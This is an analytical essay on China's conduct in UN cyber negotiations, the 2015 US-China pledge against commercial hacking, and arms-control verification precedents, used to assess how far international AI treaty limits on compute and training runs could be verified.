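# China's record in cyber, telecom and space negotiations, and what it predicts about an AI treaty

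## What China says it wants, and what checking a treaty involves

China takes part in United Nations talks on how states should behave in cyberspace, and it is a member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecom standards, radio spectrum and satellite orbits. It has drafted a treaty with Russia against weapons in outer space, and since 2023 it has proposed its own plans for governing artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government says it wants every state to help write the rules in all these fields, and in some it says it wants a treaty.

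Researchers have proposed several treaties on AI. Most would ask the states with the most advanced systems, above all the United States and China, to limit or disclose what they build. Neither country would have much reason to comply unless it could check on the other. The practical question about China's record is therefore whether it has let outsiders check its conduct, not just whether it favours rules.

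The fullest recent statement of the Chinese position is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper, or formal policy document, that the government's State Council Information Office published on 27 November 2025. It was the first on arms control since 2005, according to *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025), an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. The white paper's fourth chapter covers outer space, cyberspace and military AI. The government wants the UN to play the central role in writing rules for these fields, by broad consensus and with a stronger voice for developing countries. It rejects the idea that rules written by "certain country blocs" can replace universal ones or justify sanctions. In June 2026, it again called for AI rules to be made by broad consensus with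 the UN in a central role, in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (State Council Information Office, 2026).

China's support for new international law varies by field. For space, the government calls a legally binding agreement "the fundamental solution" and points to the draft it wrote with Russia. For cyberspace, it wants new global rules and would encourage new legal instruments once conditions permit, but it sets no date. For military AI, it asks for an international mechanism and a governance framework, but the chapter contains no request for a treaty.

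The word "verification" does not appear in the chapter. The government describes information that China supplies itself: white papers, the registration of space objects, notices about re-entering spacecraft, and public access to launch sites. In the previous chapter, on older weapons, it asks for an "internationally verifiable" treaty on the material for nuclear bombs and a protocol on biological weapons with "an effective verification mechanism". It also wants the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to make verifiable cuts. The omission is therefore hard to put down to the style of white papers. But it is still weak evidence, because the document is a summary, states have no agreed method for checking a cyber treaty, and a government may simply leave out what it has not settled. What China did in negotiations is better evidence.

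Writing about its own nuclear weapons, the Chinese government says that each state should decide voluntarily how open to be, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice. Rust reads this as a refusal to reveal more about what weapons China has and where they are. He says the reason is that Chinese officials have long thought most measures to reduce nuclear risk would make it harder for China to retaliate after a first strike.

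### Five levels of checking

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that it usually works by detecting violations. Methods differ greatly in how much they require of the state being checked, and rating this from 0 to 4 makes the cases easier to compare.

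- **Level 0, statements only.** In June 1998 China and the United States declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. The declaration gave neither side a way to find out.
- **Level 1, voluntary reporting.** Since 2007 China has sent the UN a yearly report on its military spending.
- **Level 2, monitoring from outside.** The US-Soviet arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. Diplomats call these tools national technical means.
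- **Level 3, routine inspections.** By the end of 2024 international inspectors had made 701 visits to sites in China under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, 508 of them to civilian industrial plants.
- **Level 4, inspections on demand.** In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States wanted to send teams to places on Soviet territory where instruments had picked up a suspicious tremor. Such a visit is a challenge inspection: another state's suspicion starts it, and the inspected state does not choose the place.

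The important distinction is between levels 2 and 3. A state can accept everything up to level 2 without giving foreigners access to its sites, equipment, records or staff. From level 3 upwards, verification involves such access and is therefore intrusive.

### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks show why that line is hard to cross. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the site.

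Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how the American and Soviet positions on the number of inspections changed. In the early 1960s American officials usually spoke of 20 a year, a figure based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet side would usually accept three, withdrew that offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three by the end of 1962. In April 1963 President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In their letter, contained in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they put the gap at three inspections against seven and hoped that it "should not be impossible to resolve". Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how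 inspectors would work.

They never did. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow on 15 July 1963 that he would permit no inspections. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that the treaty omitted exactly the kind of test that required intrusive verification. He also argues that the figures three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. That seems right for the final positions, though the American figure had started as a sampling rule.

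The Americans saw inspections as a source of assurance. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, told Khrushchev that inspections were central to a reliable agreement, and offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. Khrushchev did not believe this, and complained to the British ambassador that the Western governments were trying "to introduce spies into USSR". He had some grounds for suspicion, because President Dwight Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Burr and Montford relate that Khrushchev gave another reason for opposing inspections in his memoirs, where he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

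An inspection that reassures one country also exposes the other, and a country that is behind may have more to hide than one that is ahead. China follows a similar logic in keeping its nuclear force secret, since that force is much smaller than the American or Russian one. China also had its own grievance about the 1963 test ban treaty. Its leaders saw the Soviet part in the talks as a move against them, and Kennedy did hope that a ban would hold back the Chinese bomb.

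### What an AI treaty would have to check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. At first sight, AI looks easier to check than a buried bomb. Developers create the most capable AI models through training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings that use a great deal of power. Most treaty proposals therefore try to control AI through its chips.

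*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers have to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what the state says they are, and that there are no large undeclared uses.

For the declared part, each state would first list its large data centres and the number of AI chips in each. International inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras so that no chips could be removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think states could start on this immediately, because it requires access but no new technology.

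Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping in which operators log every job their chips run, and inspectors test the log, partly by re-running some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The state then shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 chips, for example, has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million, they have to judge whether a violation could fit into the remaining 200,000. They also have to add up the remainders from different sites, since developers can spread one training run across several data centres.

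Baker and colleagues list six sources of evidence for all this:

1. security features built into the chips
2. taps on the network links between chips
3. sensors for physical signals such as power use
4. protected channels for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

They expect that a full version of any one of these could eventually verify compliance by itself. However, states will probably be able to evade the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. The other three methods are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that can keep its staff loyal.

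Outsiders can find large sites without entering the country. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites that use at least about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. Using public sources and satellite images, the research group Epoch AI located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for big, visible sites, so a determined search would find more. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China.

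Outsiders can also count chips where they are made. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. None of these companies is Chinese. States could therefore track much of the supply before it reached China, but they would need China's cooperation to count chips made in Chinese factories.

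What happens inside a data centre is much harder to judge from outside. Power draw, heat and network traffic give some clues, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these clues would be enough to detect a training run that a well-resourced state wanted to disguise.

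Outside monitoring would help support an AI treaty, but it could not be enough on its own to verify limits on training. Most proposed treaties don't rely on it alone. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, so most of them need levels 3 and 4.

Some designs would be less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection of a data centre as relatively invasive only while technicians set it up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors could look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitors. Both still require a state to admit outsiders or their equipment. But Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not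 exist yet, which implies that the sooner states want a treaty, the more they will have to rely on inspectors.

Sending those inspectors would revive the dispute of 1963, this time over commercial secrets as well as military ones. Daley says a monitor at a training cluster might learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. He expects a spiral in which a state that fears leaks restricts the data it provides, and the other side grows more doubtful and asks for still more access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, says the ideal scheme would demonstrate compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Cryptographic methods may eventually come close to that, but Daley considers it conjecture that they would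 withstand a hostile state, and on present evidence he is right.

### The consensus rule, and four questions

Many of the forums where China negotiates decide by consensus, which means that a text passes without a vote if no member formally objects. Any single state can therefore block a text, or get a sentence removed by making it known that it would object. This rule keeps powerful states in the negotiations because they cannot be outvoted, but the wording has to be acceptable to the most reluctant member. Much of the blocking happens in drafting sessions, so the final document seldom shows which state refused what.

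The white paper's phrase "broad consensus" is looser than this rule, but the Chinese government is stricter on particular subjects. It insists that a treaty on bomb material be negotiated only in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. It also wants the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to decide by consensus how to safeguard Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines. A state takes little risk when it calls for a binding treaty in a forum where it holds a veto, because nobody there can impose inspections on it. The call can still be sincere. Every other member holds the same veto, and some have used it against ideas that China supported.

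Declared positions are thus a poor guide by themselves, and four questions help to assess them in any negotiation. What did China propose? Would the proposal have been legally binding? What checking did China accept for itself, as distinct from what it recommended for others? Did its later conduct match its promises?

The answers can support only a cautious forecast. Cyber security, telecoms, space and AI are a small sample, and not a random one, because people study these negotiations out of interest. The secrets at stake also differ between fields. Great powers generally dislike foreign inspectors, so a Chinese refusal is evidence about China in particular only where other powers were ready to accept the same inspection.

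## The UN cyber groups, from the first expert reports to the permanent forum of 2026

The UN General Assembly first took up the security of digital networks in 1998, and its members have negotiated over states' conduct online ever since. Wang (2025), in *Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation*, called the results "an important model for global governance in other emerging areas". Wang, who coordinates cyber and digital affairs at the Chinese foreign ministry, presumably counted AI among those areas.

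The permanent forum of 2026 followed two decades of temporary bodies. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, count eight of these between 2004 and 2025. Six were Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small panels of state-appointed experts that report by consensus. The other two were open-ended working groups (OEWGs), which any member state could join. Four of the GGEs and both OEWGs agreed on substantive reports.

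Diplomats call the combined result the framework of responsible state behaviour. It has five "pillars": a shared account of the threats, 11 norms, a statement that international law applies online, measures to build confidence, and help for countries with few cyber specialists. The norms are voluntary, so a state that ignores one does not break a treaty.

### Two codes of conduct and 11 norms

China's best-known early proposal was a code of conduct rather than a treaty. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the General Assembly an International Code of Conduct for Information Security, and in January 2015 they sent a revised version with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Governments that subscribed would promise not to use networks against international peace and security, and to cooperate against online material that incites terrorism, separatism or extremism. The 2015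 text added a promise not to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Western governments saw the promise on online material as a licence for censorship and did not support either version.

Both codes were voluntary. The 2015 version encouraged states to exchange information about their cyber strategies and to publish white papers, which is voluntary reporting, or level 1 on the five-level scale. It had no procedure for checking whether states kept their promises.

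The expert groups made more progress. Their 2013 report was the first to refer to international law, and their 2015 report contained the 11 norms. Under these norms, for example, states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime or interfere with the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. States should also help deal with attacks coming from their own territory when another country asks.

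China's experts joined the consensus both times, but the 2015 agreement was fragile. *Back to Square One?*, a commentary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, attributes that agreement partly to the experts' skilful vagueness about whether a victim could invoke self-defence or take countermeasures. The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, reports that the 2015 group almost failed over international law and ran out of time to settle its language on countermeasures.

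### The collapse of June 2017

The next group, of 25 experts, ended without a report. The experts disagreed mainly over paragraph 34 of the draft, on how international law applies to cyber operations. The UN did not publish the draft, so outsiders know about the dispute mainly from participants. Markoff (2017), in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, told the other experts on 23 June that the United States wanted clear statements on three subjects.

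**Self-defence.** Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself by force against an armed attack. If the article covers cyber operations, a state could respond to a sufficiently destructive one with military force. Cuba's expert objected that the draft set the threshold between peace and war too low and would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The Cipher Brief considered the dispute unnecessary, because Article 51 applies to every UN member whether or not a panel of experts repeats it.

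A state that has suffered an unlawful act may respond with **countermeasures**, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disabling the servers behind an attack. They must not involve force. The UN's legal experts wrote rules for countermeasures in 2001, but states have never turned them into a treaty. Cuba thought the draft would treat cyber attacks as equivalent to armed attacks. Andrei Krutskikh, the Russian president's envoy on information security, argued that states first needed reliable technical and legal ways to establish who had carried out an attack. CCDCOE points out that he was hardly consistent, since he also wanted states to recognise cyber attacks as armed attacks.

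**International humanitarian law**, also called the law of armed conflict, limits what each side in a war may do, whoever started it. For example, it forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. The objectors feared that applying it to cyber operations would make cyberwar seem normal and so help to militarise cyberspace.

Markoff called the choice between peaceful settlement and these bodies of law a "false dichotomy". She argued that a report discussing only peaceful settlement would neither deter attackers nor reassure other countries that a victim's response had legal limits. She concluded that the states refusing to affirm the law must believe they were free to act online without constraint.

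Her reply is strongest on humanitarian law, because the laws of war also cover bombing, and few people think this makes bombing more acceptable. The objectors had a better case on self-defence and countermeasures, because a state can use those rights only if it knows who attacked it, and the states with the best intelligence services would decide that for themselves. But leaving the subject out of the report did not restrain those states either. The Cipher Brief puts some of the blame on the Western side, arguing that its wish for a detailed agreement on the law doomed the talks.

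China's part in the collapse is less well documented than Cuba's. Among the objectors, only Cuba published its statement. Markoff blamed "a few participants" and named no country. CCDCOE reports that Russia, China and Cuba all objected. The Cipher Brief describes Russia and China as the main opponents and says both feared the United States would use the new language to justify retaliation.

The most interesting evidence about Chinese motives is also the weakest, because it consists of two reported remarks of which there is no public record. According to The Cipher Brief, Chinese officials said privately that they were reluctant to commit to a position on the law because China could not yet match the United States in cyber capabilities. It also reports that a Chinese negotiator complained in 2015 that the Americans do whatever they want and then call it self-defence. Both remarks fit China's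 later statements on humanitarian law, and the first resembles Khrushchev's fear of exposing Soviet weakness.

In late 2018 the General Assembly responded to the failure by creating two bodies, a working group proposed by Russia and another expert group proposed by the United States. Both agreed on reports in 2021. The experts, including China's, noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and added that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. China could evidently accept a reference to humanitarian law if the same paragraph also addressed the objectors' concern.

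### What states removed from the 2025 report

A second working group, with a five-year mandate, met from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN. Dominioni and Persi Paoli count 3,210 statements by states and 198 working papers over its 11 sessions. On 11 July 2025 the group adopted its final report, which set up a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism.

The main question at the end was whether that forum should write new rules or help states carry out the existing ones. Wang said the core task of the cyber talks was to uphold and keep developing the rules. He saw the talks as more like the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which created a body of rules from nothing, than the UN programme of action against the illegal trade in small arms, in which countries take practical steps towards a goal they already share.

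This comparison omits the NPT's requirement that states joining without nuclear weapons accept international inspections of their nuclear material. The cyber framework has nothing similar. Wang conceded that countries' compliance with international rules in general was "far from satisfactory". He proposed strengthening multilateral institutions but did not suggest that anyone should monitor compliance.

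Gafoor's text went through four versions. Digital Watch, a Geneva-based observatory, followed the talks, and its *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* shows what delegations removed or weakened.

| Text in the drafts | What happened to it | States that objected | China's recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call to use digital technology for "exclusively" peaceful purposes | "Exclusively" came out | United States, Italy, Brazil, El Salvador | Wanted to keep the word |
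| A test for when a cyber operation counts as a use of force | Came out | Russia, Cuba, Iran and others | None reported |
| References to humanitarian law that many states wanted | Not in the final text | Russia, China, Cuba, Iran and others | Called its applicability contentious |
| A separate thematic group on international law | Came out | United States, EU, Australia, China and others | Said it upset the balance between norms and law |
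| A plan to compile proposals for new norms | Much weaker in the final text | United States, Netherlands, Canada and others | Criticised the opponents of new norms |
| Adoption of a checklist for carrying out the norms | Postponed for more discussion | Russia, Iran | None reported |

China got only some of what it wanted. Its clearest success was on humanitarian law, where the material cut included a reference to a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations. An international conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent had adopted that resolution by consensus in October 2024. Russia disputed that the work on civilians had consensus.

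The final version of the report still affirms that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies online, according to Digital Watch. Two advocacy and research groups, Stimson Center (2025) and Global Partners Digital (*The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born*, 2025), write that it also lost previously agreed language on the applicability of international law, which goes too far if they mean the general principle.

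The United States opposed the thematic group on law because some states had said they would use it to push for new binding obligations. The Stimson Center writes that such worries about a treaty effectively killed the group. China also opposed it, even though China was asking for new rules. China also didn't sponsor the concept for a UN convention on information security that Russia had submitted with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. If China had urgently wanted a cyber treaty, it would probably have backed at least one of the two, so in mid-2025 it seems to have cared more about keeping a treaty possible than about getting one.

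The final report does keep that option open. It allows states to discuss additional binding obligations "if appropriate", a phrase that commits nobody.

### The checklist and the outsiders

The Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions listed steps governments could take to put each norm into practice. Ireland called it an effective tool for building capacity, and the Stimson Center thought it would make commitments more tangible. Russia and Iran said that states had not discussed it fully enough to adopt it.

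The evidence does not show that China opposed the checklist. Digital Watch does not name China among the opponents, and Wang did not mention the checklist in his published remarks. In the same debate, China reminded delegates of its own initiative on data security. The Stimson Center thinks the checklist was probably dropped in a trade over language on new norms. China favoured such language, so it may have benefited from the trade without asking for it.

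Even if states had adopted the checklist, it would have added little verification. Governments would have used it to assess themselves, and nobody else would have had a right to see or test their answers, so it would have stayed at level 1.

China's position is much clearer on companies, charities and universities, which the UN calls stakeholders. Wang called their participation "an important supplement but not a must" and pointed out that the expert groups had written the 11 norms without them. He also accused some of them of spreading disinformation for foreign governments. The draft rules would have required a state that objected to an organisation to hold informal consultations about its objection afterwards. China refused to accept this requirement.

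Global Partners Digital, which wants wider access, says that Russia and China led years of unexplained objections to outside applicants. The final rules left each state's veto largely intact and mainly added a firmer timetable for telling applicants the result. This matters for verification because security companies and researchers investigate many of the attacks that governments argue about. If they are shut out, the forum loses some of the people best placed to contradict a government's account of its own behaviour. There is no sign that China gave this as a reason for its objections, and it may simply want states to run the process.

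### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The new forum holds a plenary session every year and a review conference every five years. It also has two thematic groups, one for specific threats and one for capacity-building. Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired its first meeting on 30 and 31 March 2026.

The disagreement over new rules continued. According to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026), the United States said it would not support anything that implied gaps in existing international law or created binding obligations. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* notes that China was the only delegation to stress that developing the framework further was as important as carrying it out.

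States spent much of 2026 on procedure. López wanted to consult them informally and then appoint two people to lead each thematic group. Russia, supported by China, Iran, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba, argued that the members had to approve the appointments by consensus. López made the appointments anyway. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists Australia and Egypt for the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the other group.

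At the first full plenary, on 20 July, the Chinese delegate objected to letting the chair choose the discussion topics with the most support, saying this would "turn consensus into a certain kind of voting" (machine transcript of United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). The delegate added that countries that wanted to hear from non-governmental organisations could meet them in another conference room.

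China thus wants the consensus rule to cover even the agenda of an informal discussion group. Israel is also strict about the rule and wants consensus on both procedure and substance. If each member can veto topics, any of them could block discussion of a monitoring proposal.

Two days later the debate turned to international law. China asked for "greater prudence" in applying humanitarian law to cyberspace, according to the UN transcript of the meeting. The law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. China argued that this was already hard in a cyber conflict and had become harder now that large technology companies from "certain countries" were deeply involved in geopolitical conflicts. China also said major countries should use cyber technologies "with caution" during armed conflicts, which comes close to accepting that they will use them.

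In the same statement, China gave its strongest support so far for a cyber treaty. It said that states should discuss and conclude a new international legal instrument, and it called Russia's proposed convention "a very good basis for discussion". Eight months earlier, in its white paper on arms control, the government had wanted to encourage new instruments only once conditions permitted. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information-security association NAIIS, confirms that Russia pressed for binding agreements at the same session.

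Few other states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. South Korea and Israel saw no need for one, and Ireland called it premature. France remarked that the keenest supporters of a new treaty were the states now violating existing law. Kiribati, which had sent a delegation of three, objected on more practical grounds. It had spent three years negotiating the UN's convention on cybercrime, and its delegate said its networks at home were "not one day better defended" at the end. Brazil took a middle position and saw no contradiction between applying existing law and one day adding special rules.

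The United States rejects a treaty outright and can veto any text, so the talks have not yet tested what terms China would accept, including any on inspections.

### Frontier models and digital sovereignty

AI has given China a new argument for global rules. In *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*, delivered at a conference in Geneva on 4 May 2026, Wang (2026) said that an American company, which he did not name, had recently released a model with exceptional abilities in both cyber attack and defence. He was most worried about how the United States was managing the risk. He said that only a small group of companies and institutions had taken part in security tests of the model, and he criticised the practice of "using corporate rules as a substitute for national rules".

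Wang called for guardrails on frontier models (the most capable ones) and for international rules on AI and cyber security. He wanted one of the thematic groups to discuss the effects of AI, and he said China was open to cyber talks with the United States. His complaint about limited testing has some merit, because other countries' networks are exposed to a model they have had no chance to examine. But he did not offer outsiders access to Chinese models in return.

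China submitted a fuller statement to the July plenary, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It opens by warning that somebody has "openly broken" the taboo on cyber warfare and that AI is lowering the threshold for attacks. China then asks all countries to apply the UN Charter online, oppose aggression by cyber means and prevent a cyber arms race.

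One passage reads almost like a treaty article: "No country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means". The sectors China lists include energy, water, transport, finance and public services, but also defence science, technology and industry, which armies would usually regard as a military target. The rule has no exception for wartime, and the paper offers no way to determine whether a state has broken it.

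The main new idea in China's position paper on global cyber governance is digital sovereignty. China has long defended cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state governs the networks and data within its borders. The foreign ministry presented digital sovereignty as the next important principle, according to a notice reprinted in TMTPost's *中国发布《中国关于数智时代全球网络治理的立场文件》* (2026). Under it, every country may choose its own path of technological development, including in AI, and decide which AI technologies, products and services to use. The ministry writes that "no country should be forced to take sides."

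In the same part of the paper, China criticises "over-securitization", technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements, and asks for open supply chains. The principle therefore looks partly like a defence of Chinese companies' access to foreign markets. It could also become an argument against international limits on AI, since a limit on training restricts a country's path of development. The principle is compatible with a limit that a state accepts voluntarily, as states do with any treaty, but the paper does not discuss that case.

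Some of China's other requests are familiar. It wants governments to keep the leading role in running the internet, with companies and other groups taking part, and it does not want small groups of countries to write rules for everyone else. It also wants global principles for moving data across borders.

Near the end, in the sentence most relevant to an AI treaty, China says countries should promote "global standards and system for testing and assessing the risk levels" of large AI models. If states took this literally, the standards would cover Chinese models as well as American ones.

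The ministry does not say who would run the tests, whether foreigners would take part, or what would happen to a model that did badly, so it is unclear how much checking would be involved. Each country could test its own models by a common method and publish the results, which would be level 1. An international body could instead send its own testers to examine models before release. They would need access to a developer's systems and staff, and regular visits of this kind would amount to level 3.

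Even demanding tests would answer only some of the questions a treaty raises. They could show that a model can find and exploit software flaws, but not whether an army had used it to attack a power grid or whether a state was training another model in secret.

### Who has asked for compliance checks

China's position paper, Wang's two sets of remarks and China's statements at the July plenary contain no procedure for checking states' compliance. The closest idea raised around the UN talks is an international body that would establish who had carried out an attack. In 2017, The Cipher Brief dismissed calls for such a body, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, arguing that the United States and Britain would not want to share the intelligence on which their accusations often rest.

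States still raise the idea. In July 2026 Cuba complained that no multilateral mechanism could impartially determine the origin of a cyber incident. The previous summer, Cameroon had asked for a working group on accountability for attacks on critical health infrastructure. Wang wanted the new forum to prioritize "attribution evidence", along with data and supply-chain security. A debate about standards of evidence could eventually lead to some form of checking, but it could also make accusations harder to bring.

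States have agreed to much looser measures. More than 100 have published their views on how international law applies online, either alone or through a regional organisation, and the EU has presented an overview of how its members carry out the norms. Governments have also set up a directory of contacts to reach each other after an incident. The directory may prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't give any state the right to inspect another's systems.

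The UN cyber process has reached level 1, and only in a weak form, because states choose what to report and no one has to confirm it. China has not accepted outside checking of its conduct there, but no other major power has offered to accept it either, and the United States has rejected even new binding obligations. So the cyber talks provide little direct evidence of how China would respond to a serious request for inspections. They do show that China's chief cyber diplomat considers a framework without inspections a success that other fields could copy.

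## The 2015 promise on commercial hacking, and who decides who attacked

The UN's cyber norms are broad, and states have never agreed how to tell whether anyone is keeping them. At the White House on 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama made a narrower promise that neither government would hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The deal included no inspectors, but security companies had been tracking Chinese intrusions for years and continued to do so. The promise is therefore a good test of how China treats a commitment that others can check only from outside.

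### A promise made under threat of sanctions

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against people and companies behind serious cyber attacks or thefts. By late August Obama's officials were debating whether to use them on China, according to Hackett (2015), in *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage*. Xi's first state visit to the United States was weeks away.

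China responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate, Segal told a US congressional commission (*U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, 2022). The talks lasted four days, according to a memo from Congress's research service (Morrison, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, 2019). The United States did not impose the sanctions.

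The United States and China agreed in 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage, according to the fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (White House, 2015). To prove a breach, an accuser would have to show that the hackers worked for the state or with its knowledge, took commercial secrets, and did so to help a business.

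The promise did not cover ordinary spying, which the United States regards as legitimate. When American officials suspected China of stealing the US government's personnel files, the director of national intelligence said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese". Segal doubts that Chinese officials ever accepted the distinction between commercial and ordinary spying, and notes that several close US allies also spy for commercial gain. But China made similar agreements with Britain, Canada and Australia, and the G20 countries adopted almost the same wording that November.

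The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about attacks. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of the answers, and a hotline would handle urgent cases. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports that China declared the hotline open in August 2016. Officials met once in 2015, twice in 2016 and again in October 2017. Morrison writes that the trade dispute may then have led to a suspension of the meetings. The AI incident channel that the two countries discussed in 2026 could be just as vulnerable to an unrelated dispute.

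This procedure was level 1 on the five-level scale, because each government decided what to tell the other. Obama relied more on outside monitoring, or level 2. At the press conference (*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, White House, 2015), he asked "are words followed by actions?" and said his government would be watching. He also kept the option of sanctions.

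### What the security companies counted

The most detailed public count is in *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. The report covers 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. FireEye used its own investigations, monitoring service and threat data to count compromises, which it defined as cases where one of these groups got into a victim's network remotely. It found 262 from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

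According to Segal, the monthly figure fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

FireEye was more cautious, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China might have wanted to avoid bad publicity. Thirteen groups went on breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. In the spring of 2016, for example, three groups entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, though FireEye did not see them take anything. Another group collected files on navigation software, which has military as well as commercial uses, at an American technology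 company. FireEye says such a case is hard to classify without knowing what the thieves did with the data.

The count has weaknesses too. The national-security blog emptywheel points out that FireEye did not show where the decline occurred, and that companies might later discover intrusions that started months or years earlier. The latest months in any such count therefore tend to look quieter than they were. But late discoveries probably don't explain the whole decline. In August 2018, US intelligence official Michael Moss said that Chinese activity was still at "volumes significantly lower" than before the promise. Morrison notes that the US government has published no statistics to support this.

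Other evidence was less favourable to China. The Christian Science Monitor reported that CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, had detected intrusions within three weeks of the promise. In October 2018 CrowdStrike ranked China as the most prolific state attacker in the first half of that year. Its 2025 report found that Chinese cyber-espionage had risen 150% in a year, according to The Daily Upside's *Combating Cyber-Espionage Requires Enterprises to Keep Their Eyes on the Endgame*. But that figure covers all espionage, so it is weak evidence about the theft of trade secrets, the only subject of the 2015 promise.

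### The American findings of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks and theft from them. President Donald Trump cited this finding in a memorandum ordering action on tariffs (Federal Register, 2018). The United States made this finding as a party to the dispute, and it had a trade policy to justify.

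Weeks later *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that plainly broke the agreement. It attributed this partly to the wording, which covered only support that a government gave "knowingly" and so may have encouraged China to use hackers whose links to the state it could deny.

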